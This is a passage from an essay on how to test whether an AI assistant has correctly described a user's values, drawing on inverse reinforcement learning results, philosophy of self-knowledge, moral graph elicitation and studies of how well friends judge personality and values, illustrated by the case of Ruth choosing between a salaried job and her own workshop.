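Prediction has a deeper problem. Even an AI that predicts every choice correctly may be wrong about the values behind them. Ruth has kept her job for nine years, and at least two accounts of her fit that fact:

security first + acts on her values = keeps the job

independence first + acts against her values = keeps the job

If the second account reverses all her values and says she always chooses what she values least, it predicts the same choice as the first account every time. No number of held-out choices can distinguish the two, even though the second sounds perverse.

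Ng and Russell had described a milder version of this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), a paper about inferring what people want from how they behave. Even if people always act on their values, many sets of values fit the same behaviour. For example, someone who cares about nothing has no reason to prefer one option to another, so anything she does is consistent with her values.

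*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) explains the behaviour of a person who makes mistakes in terms of their values and a planner, which turns those values into actions and includes the person's biases. The paper proves that any set of values fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof assumes that the observer can already predict the person perfectly, so better prediction would not help identify their values.

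Preferring simpler accounts does not rule out the perverse one. If a computer program describes Ruth's real values and planner, putting a minus sign in front of each gives the perverse account and makes the program barely longer. An even simpler account says that Ruth values doing whatever she does. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that this argument depends on using a reasonable programming language and is only partly formal. They conclude that an AI needs assumptions about how people's values relate to their actions, and that it can't get these from observation alone.

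People make such assumptions about one another all the time and mostly agree on them. Nobody who knows Ruth thinks she systematically does the opposite of what she wants, which rules out the perverse account, but other accounts are more believable. Ruth may put independence first but greatly overestimate the chance that a new workshop will fail. She would then refuse the lease, as someone who puts security first might, and an AI could easily mistake her false belief for a value.

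These two accounts do make different predictions. If fear of failure was holding Ruth back, seeing reliable figures on how many workshops survive should make her much more willing to sign. If she accepts the figures but still refuses because even a small risk is too much for her, it becomes more likely that she puts security first.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch made a similar point mathematically in 2021. They assumed that people choose better options more often than worse ones, with a certain amount of randomness. Under that assumption, seeing someone act on the same values in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann say that watching someone in many situations does not necessarily help. The two results are compatible because only Cao and colleagues assume they know how people's mistakes arise. How much the AI can learn about Ruth's values from her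 choices therefore depends on how well it understands her mistakes.

### Habit, circumstance and conduct

Tomas has played the organ at his church every Sunday for years. An AI could correctly predict that he will play next Sunday just by assuming he will do what he did last week, without knowing whether he plays out of faith, for the music, or because nobody else can. When a test includes repeated decisions, researchers should therefore also compare the AI with a rule that repeats the person's last choice.

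A new situation is more informative. If the parish hires a second organist and Tomas still turns up every week, he is no longer playing because the church needs him. Similarly, Ruth's choices after her daughter leaves home would help show whether she kept her job for her daughter's sake or her own. The AI has to predict these choices, since it is easy to explain them afterwards.

Most tests of digital twins use survey answers rather than behavior. Park and colleagues also had their participants play five games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with someone else. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's error was 0.27 when it had demographic details and 0.29 when it had the interview and survey answers. When participants repeated the games two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21.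 The interviews and surveys had improved the model's predictions of people's opinions and personality traits, but they did not improve its predictions of choices in the games.

This is partly because the model's players stayed too close to the choices that would earn them the most. Park and colleagues also suggest that interviews reveal the values people express, but not how those values hold up when money or reputation is at stake. Choices about small sums in an experiment are an imperfect guide to bigger decisions, since someone who keeps the money in a game may be very generous to her sister.

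The best choices for testing a claim about values are therefore new to the person, require her to give something up, and make her choose between the two values. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) applies part of this idea by testing its system on people and products the system has not seen. An AI that has only memorised what someone buys can't pass such a test. But the purchases are hypothetical, so they don't require a real sacrifice, such as giving up a salary.

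Such choices are also rare. Suppose a demographic guess is right about 60 percent of the time and the AI gets 15 of Ruth's 20 held-out choices right. An AI no more accurate than the demographic guess would do at least that well about one time in eight. It would take roughly 140 choices between two options to show reliably that an AI is right 70 percent of the time rather than 60. A developer can reach that number by combining many users' choices, but the result would show how well the AI predicts people in general. Ruth might make only five decisions comparable to signing the lease in her life, including the lease itself.

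## Considered judgement and the views of people who know the user

Choices as big as signing a lease are too rare to show on their own what Ruth values. A developer could instead seek a better judgement than her quick "exactly right", either from Ruth after careful thought or from people who have known her for years. How much weight Ruth's own judgement deserves depends on what she is doing when she says what she values, and philosophers disagree about that.

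### Whether people discover their values or decide them

Most philosophers think people have first-person authority, which means that what someone sincerely says about her own mind normally counts for more than anyone else's opinion of it. Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, rejects the usual explanation, that people have a special kind of access to their own thoughts. He argues that they work out their own beliefs and desires with the same mental faculty they use on other people. They have more evidence about themselves, because they can hear their own inner speech and see their own mental images, but they still have to interpret it. Ruth may have often told herself that she can't stand the office, but she still has to infer whether that means she wants independence or a nicer manager.

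He suggests that people don't notice they are interpreting because the faculty, as a shortcut, treats someone's belief that she is in a certain state of mind as conclusive. Ruth's conclusion about herself would therefore feel like something she simply knows.

Carruthers's main example is a long series of experiments in which people write an essay against their own opinion, such as students arguing for higher tuition fees. Those who feel they chose freely to write it report a more favourable opinion of higher fees afterwards. Those who feel they had little choice don't. Their essays argue the case just as well, so the arguments can't explain the difference. Carruthers thinks the first group feel bad about having written the essay and pick the answer that makes them feel better. If the researchers first ask them how important the subject is, they say it hardly matters, and then report that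 they oppose higher fees as much as ever. He argues that if the people who reported a more favourable opinion had been directly aware of their real one, they would have known they were lying and felt worse.

If he is right, Ruth's answer may depend on what she has just done. After turning down a workshop she had wanted, she might find it comforting to say that security matters more to her anyway.

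One philosopher commenting on Carruthers's essay objected that people can make such mistakes and still know their own minds better than they know other people's. Carruthers accepts that people's reports of their attitudes are generally reliable. Allen and May conclude in *Does opacity undermine privileged access?* that it isn't clear that his theory can preserve the advantage people are supposed to have over outsiders. Whatever explains it, people do seem to have some advantage, since Morris and colleagues' participants knew more about how they had chosen than observers who saw all their choices.

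The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel also thinks people can be wrong about their attitudes, but for a different reason. In his view, having an attitude mostly means being disposed to act, feel and think in certain ways. If Ruth sincerely says that independence comes first but dreads every threat to her salary, she has only some of the dispositions of someone who values independence more, so it isn't quite right to say either that she does or that she doesn't.

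Richard Moran thinks this approach leaves something out. In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, he connects self-knowledge with the difference between a person's own point of view and an observer's. If someone asks Ruth whether she thinks it will rain, she looks at the sky rather than into her own mind. She can answer a question about her values in a similar way, by considering whether independence is worth more than a steady wage. Her answer is then closer to a decision than to a report. Other people can't answer for her in this way, however well they know her, because they can't make up her mind for her.

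Philosophers often call this feature of self-knowledge transparency. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Opacity of Mind* points out that Carruthers instead uses "transparent" to mean access to one's own mind that needs no interpretation, so the two positions are less directly opposed than they sound. Ruth could be a poor observer of what she has valued so far and still have the authority to decide what to put first.

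Charles Taylor's views are close to Moran's. *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* traces his idea of strong evaluation to a paper he published in 1976. He argues that people judge some of their wants as nobler or more worthwhile than others. He also holds that putting a feeling into words can change it. Someone who comes to see her guilt as baseless no longer feels quite the same guilt. If Ruth came to see her wish for a steady wage as cowardice, the wage would probably matter less to her than if she came to see the wish as care for her daughter.

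Even on this view, agreeing with a description isn't always enough to make it true. If Ruth says she is torn between freedom and security, she is almost certainly right, because much of being torn is having such doubts. But she could be wrong to say she is wholeheartedly for freedom, since she may have doubts she hasn't noticed. Her agreement is therefore most trustworthy when the assistant tells her that she is torn. However, that is nearly a Barnum statement, and most of Forer's students accepted something like it.

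### When a user lives by the AI's description

Suppose Ruth accepts in January a description of her as someone who puts independence first. She signs a lease in March, and a year later she is still turning down salaried jobs. On Carruthers's account, her agreement was an interpretation of herself that may have been wrong. She could have spent the year acting on a mistake and worrying about money more than she had expected, or her values could have changed during that time. On Moran's and Taylor's accounts, she may have made up her mind when she agreed, so that the description became true partly because she accepted it.

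Neither account shows that the assistant understood Ruth in January. If it had told her that she put security first, she might have decided to live by that, and the assistant would have seemed just as perceptive a year later. If users adopted whatever description they read, any description would pass a test on their later choices, even one based on no information about them. A fair test compares the description with what Ruth said and did before she read it. Her later conduct is still somewhat better evidence than her later words, since the false brain readings about charity changed what people said but not what they gave.

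Her reason for agreeing also matters. If she agrees because independence seems worth the risk, she has made a decision. But she might agree because the assistant has read six months of her messages and ought to know. She is then judging herself as a stranger with the same file might, and by Moran's standard she hasn't made up her mind. An assistant that introduces its claim with "your messages show" encourages her to agree for the second reason. Asking whether independence is worth giving up a steady wage would better help her decide, but her answer still wouldn't show whether the assistant's inference had been right.

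### What makes an endorsement considered

Considered endorsement requires facts, counterarguments and time to reflect. It also requires that the system whose description Ruth is judging doesn't steer her.

Ruth needs the facts because she may be overestimating the risk that the workshop will fail, and that mistake would make her look as if she put security first. She needs counterarguments because people who read a description of themselves tend to look for reasons why it fits, and those reasons can make a false description more convincing. So someone should also give her the best case that she does put security first, citing her nine years in the job and her savings.

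A delay lets the mood of the conversation pass and weakens the description's influence. It is also better to ask Ruth before she decides about the lease. If she reflects just after signing it or turning it down, she may settle on whichever answer justifies what she did, as Carruthers's essay-writers suggest.

Steering by the assistant is the hardest problem to rule out. If the assistant chooses which facts Ruth sees and writes both sides of the argument, her endorsement may reflect what it chose to show her. Another person or system could write the two descriptions in the same style, without telling Ruth which one came from the assistant, and reverse their order for half of all users. If people's answers depend on the order, their endorsements aren't settled enough to use as a criterion.

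Reflection could make users' approval better evidence that a description is right. In the earlier example, users approve 90 of 100 right descriptions and 80 of 100 wrong ones, so their immediate approval raises the probability that a description is right only from 0.5 to 0.53. Suppose that on reflection they withdraw approval from 5 of those right descriptions and 40 of the wrong ones. These withdrawal rates are invented, but with them users still endorse 125 descriptions, of which 85 are right, and the probability rises to 0.68. Reflection could also make approval weaker evidence, if people used the time to find more reasons for a description they had already accepted.

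### Asking people to write down what they care about

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an ideal version of considered endorsement called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) objects that this treats people as black boxes whose wishes the AI has to simulate. It argues that it is better to ask people what they care about and write it down in a form they can check.

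Researchers tested a method called moral graph elicitation on a representative sample of 500 Americans. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot, such as what a Christian girl considering an abortion should do. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what the chatbot should pay attention to in its answer. If someone replied with a slogan, GPT-4 could ask what good thing the slogan was meant to protect, when they had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so.

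GPT-4 had to identify participants' values, defined as things a person attends to when choosing that are not just a means to something else. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs one that is open and wants one that is intimate, but only the wish for intimacy counts as a value. GPT-4 wrote the values on a card, which participants could edit until they were satisfied. Ninety-seven percent of participants got a card, and the median participant finished the whole process in 15 minutes.

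Participants then read stories, also written by GPT-4, in which someone moves from one value to another. They said whether that person had become wiser. When most said yes, the researchers drew a link from the less wise value to the wiser one. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 links.

Eighty-nine percent of participants felt well represented, and those who had started with ideological statements were as likely as the rest to say that their values expressed what they cared about. Participants also saw one value that others had voted wiser than theirs and one that others had voted less wise, and 89 percent thought their own value's position was fair. Klingefjord and colleagues present these ratings as evidence that the process is legitimate, meaning that the people it affects endorse it, and the ratings do support that claim.

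People's approval of their cards is much weaker evidence that the cards were accurate. They could edit their cards until they were satisfied, so few were likely to say they were dissatisfied. Nobody rated somebody else's card, so we don't know how often people would approve a card that was wrong for them. The researchers did compare their method with one in which people vote on short statements about how an AI should behave, and theirs got higher ratings on every relevant question. But that comparison doesn't test whether people can tell right cards from wrong ones.

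One of their results suggests that the cards may have been easy to accept. Participants saw a mixture of cards written for their own question and for the other two, and chose the ones they thought would be wise to apply to their own. They chose 38.2 percent of the cards written for their question and 38.3 percent of the others. The researchers take this to mean that the values apply beyond the situation they came from, but the rates would also be similar if the cards were so agreeable that they suited almost any situation. The researchers had also picked cards that resembled the participant's own, which may partly explain the result.

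The votes on wisdom have a related weakness, because Klingefjord and colleagues designed the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. The graph contained only one small cycle, so the votes were mostly consistent, but that could be because GPT-4 wrote all the stories. The researchers could have tested this by also showing people the reverse of each story. If participants thought the character had grown wiser in both directions, their votes would reflect GPT-4's writing more than wisdom. The researchers suggest eventually using real accounts of how users' values changed, which would help.

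Many participants said they came away with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. Carruthers might say they had a new interpretation of themselves, which could be wrong. Taylor, whose work inspired the method, might say that finding the words had helped to form the value. One of Yun's participants raised the same difficulty when he suspected that his questionnaire showed what he wanted to believe, and a rating of how well a card fits can't resolve it.

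The interview has advantages over asking Ruth whether a description is right. It makes her recall actual choices, and people who have never acted on a value would find it hard to describe in detail what they pay attention to when acting on it. But the interview gives her no time to reconsider, nobody argues against her card, and the same system runs the interview and drafts the card. A developer could ask her again a month later and show her a rival card written from her past choices.

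### What other people can see

Friends and relatives could also be asked whether an AI has understood the user's values. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl tested the common belief that people know themselves best. Participants wore a recorder that switched on at intervals over four days. The researchers compared the recordings with how the participants, and people close to them, had rated the participants' usual behaviour. The two sets of ratings were about equally accurate overall. Self-ratings were more accurate for some behaviours, such as arguing, while ratings by friends and relatives were more accurate for others, such as going to class.

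Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, proposed that people are better judges of their own traits when these are hard for others to observe, such as anxiety. Others should be better judges of traits that are flattering or embarrassing to have, such as intelligence, because people have too much at stake to judge these calmly in themselves. To test this, she had 165 people rate themselves and collected ratings of each from four friends and up to four strangers.

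She also needed a measure of what the people were really like. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), she describes having participants tell a stern experimenter, in a speech, what they liked and disliked about their bodies. A camera recorded nervous movements of their hands and mouths. People's own ratings predicted such signs of anxiety better than their friends' ratings did. Friends did better on intelligence and creativity. The two did equally well on talkativeness and assertiveness, although she had predicted in her essay that friends would judge outward behaviour better.

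Friends rated people more favourably than those people rated themselves, but the people they rated highest on intelligence and creativity tended to score highest. In Cronbach's terms, friends misjudged the overall level but were roughly right about the differences between individuals. By contrast, people's ratings of their own intelligence and looks had "almost no relationship to reality", as Vazire put it in an article for the Association for Psychological Science.

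Values are internal, which favours Ruth in Vazire's model, but some are also flattering, which favours her friends. Nearly everyone would like to be kind and uninterested in status, so a friend may be the better judge of whether someone really is. Independence and security are both respectable things to want, so Ruth has less reason to deceive herself about which matters more to her, and her friends probably have less of an advantage. Vazire studied personality traits, so applying the model to values is an inference.

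*A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five* (Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues, 2014) measured how closely people's ratings of their own values matched ratings by someone who knew them well. The study used two samples of about 100 people, and each participant and the person who knew them filled in the same questionnaires about the participant (Dobewall, 2013, *Human values and subjective well-being*). The median correlation was 0.47 for four broad groups of Schwartz's values and 0.50 for six values from an Estonian questionnaire, compared with 0.51 for personality traits.

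That is better agreement than one might expect, because, as Dobewall notes, a value can show in many kinds of behaviour and one act can express several values. Knowing what most people value wouldn't have helped the informants, since each correlation compares different people on the same value. But if the ratings follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.47 means that Ruth's sister would put her on the same side of the average as Ruth puts herself only about 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing.

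Short questionnaires are also imprecise, which lowers the correlation. Researchers correct for this by dividing it by the square root of the two questionnaires' reliabilities multiplied together. A reliability of about 0.72 for each, which is typical of the questionnaire on Schwartz's values, gives

0.47 / √(0.72 × 0.72) = 0.65.

Dobewall and colleagues conclude that people can judge the values of those they know well with "remarkable accuracy". But they measured whether informants agreed with people's descriptions of themselves, and the informants may have agreed partly because they had heard those descriptions before. If Ruth has told her sister for years that she longs to be her own boss, her sister may repeat this on the questionnaire, and both could be wrong.

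An informant adds most when her errors are independent of the user's. Suppose Ruth's agreement and her sister's each have a likelihood ratio of 2. If their errors are independent, the ratios multiply to 4, which raises the probability that a description is right from 0.5 to 0.80. If her sister only repeats what Ruth says, the probability rises to 0.67, the same as with Ruth's agreement alone.

A researcher can make informants more independent by asking them for events before opinions, such as a time when Ruth had to choose between money and freedom. Asking people from different parts of her life also helps, since a colleague and a sister will have seen different choices. The informants don't need to read the assistant's description, which keeps her conversations private. They can fill in the values questionnaire about Ruth, and the researcher can compare their answers with the assistant's.

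### Ruth, her sister and six weeks of thought

Ruth's sister, Hannah, fills in the questionnaire and puts security well ahead of independence. She mentions the nine years, the savings and the partnership Ruth refused twice. She also remembers that Ruth once rang her in a panic when her pay came a few days late. Ruth had forgotten this, and the assistant had no record of it.

Ruth then spends six weeks on the question. An accountant works out what the workshop would earn. She talks to a cabinetmaker who had to close his business, and a friend makes the best case for staying in insurance. By the end she thinks neither description is right. She mostly wants to make furniture, and she would happily do it for a wage in someone else's workshop, although she would earn a third less than she does now and still have a boss.

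Hannah's answer corrects an omission in Ruth's first reaction. When Ruth said "exactly right", she was thinking about the workshop and her manager, not about what she had done over nine years. But Hannah saw what Ruth did without always knowing why. She may have mistaken Ruth's distrust of the friend who offered the partnership for a fear of losing money. Hannah isn't neutral either, because Ruth helps to pay their mother's rent, and Hannah would be relieved if Ruth kept her salary. Some of the relatives who predicted patients' treatment choices also failed to put their own wishes aside.

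After six weeks of thought, Ruth corrected a different mistake. She, Hannah and the assistant had all assumed that the choice was between independence and security, because the assistant had framed it that way. Putting the same question to any number of informants would not have revealed this. Ruth can't learn from reflection whether she will act on her conclusion, but Hannah can help again, because she remembers that Ruth once decided, after just as much thought, to train as a teacher and never applied.

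Averaging the three answers would make little sense, because they suit different tasks. Hannah's answer should count for a lot when forecasting what Ruth will do next year, and Ruth's considered answer should count for a lot when advising her on what to do. Moran would add that whether Ruth's considered answer turns out to be true is partly up to her. The assistant's original claim was wrong judged against either answer, although Ruth had approved it at once.

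Putting every user through six weeks of this would be too expensive. A developer could do it with 200 users who had approved their descriptions immediately and count how many still approved of them at the end. If 140 did, the developer would know that about 70 percent of quick approvals last, give or take 6 points. The figure would apply only to similar users and descriptions, and some of the approvals that lasted would still be mistaken.

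Another choice could help in Ruth's case. If a furniture maker offers her a job at two-thirds of her present salary, she should refuse it if she values security most. She should also refuse if she values independence most, since she would still be working for someone else and would have less money to start out on her own. Only her considered answer predicts that she will accept. If she turns the job down, Hannah may have been right about her, or Ruth may have wanted the job but been unable to afford the pay cut.
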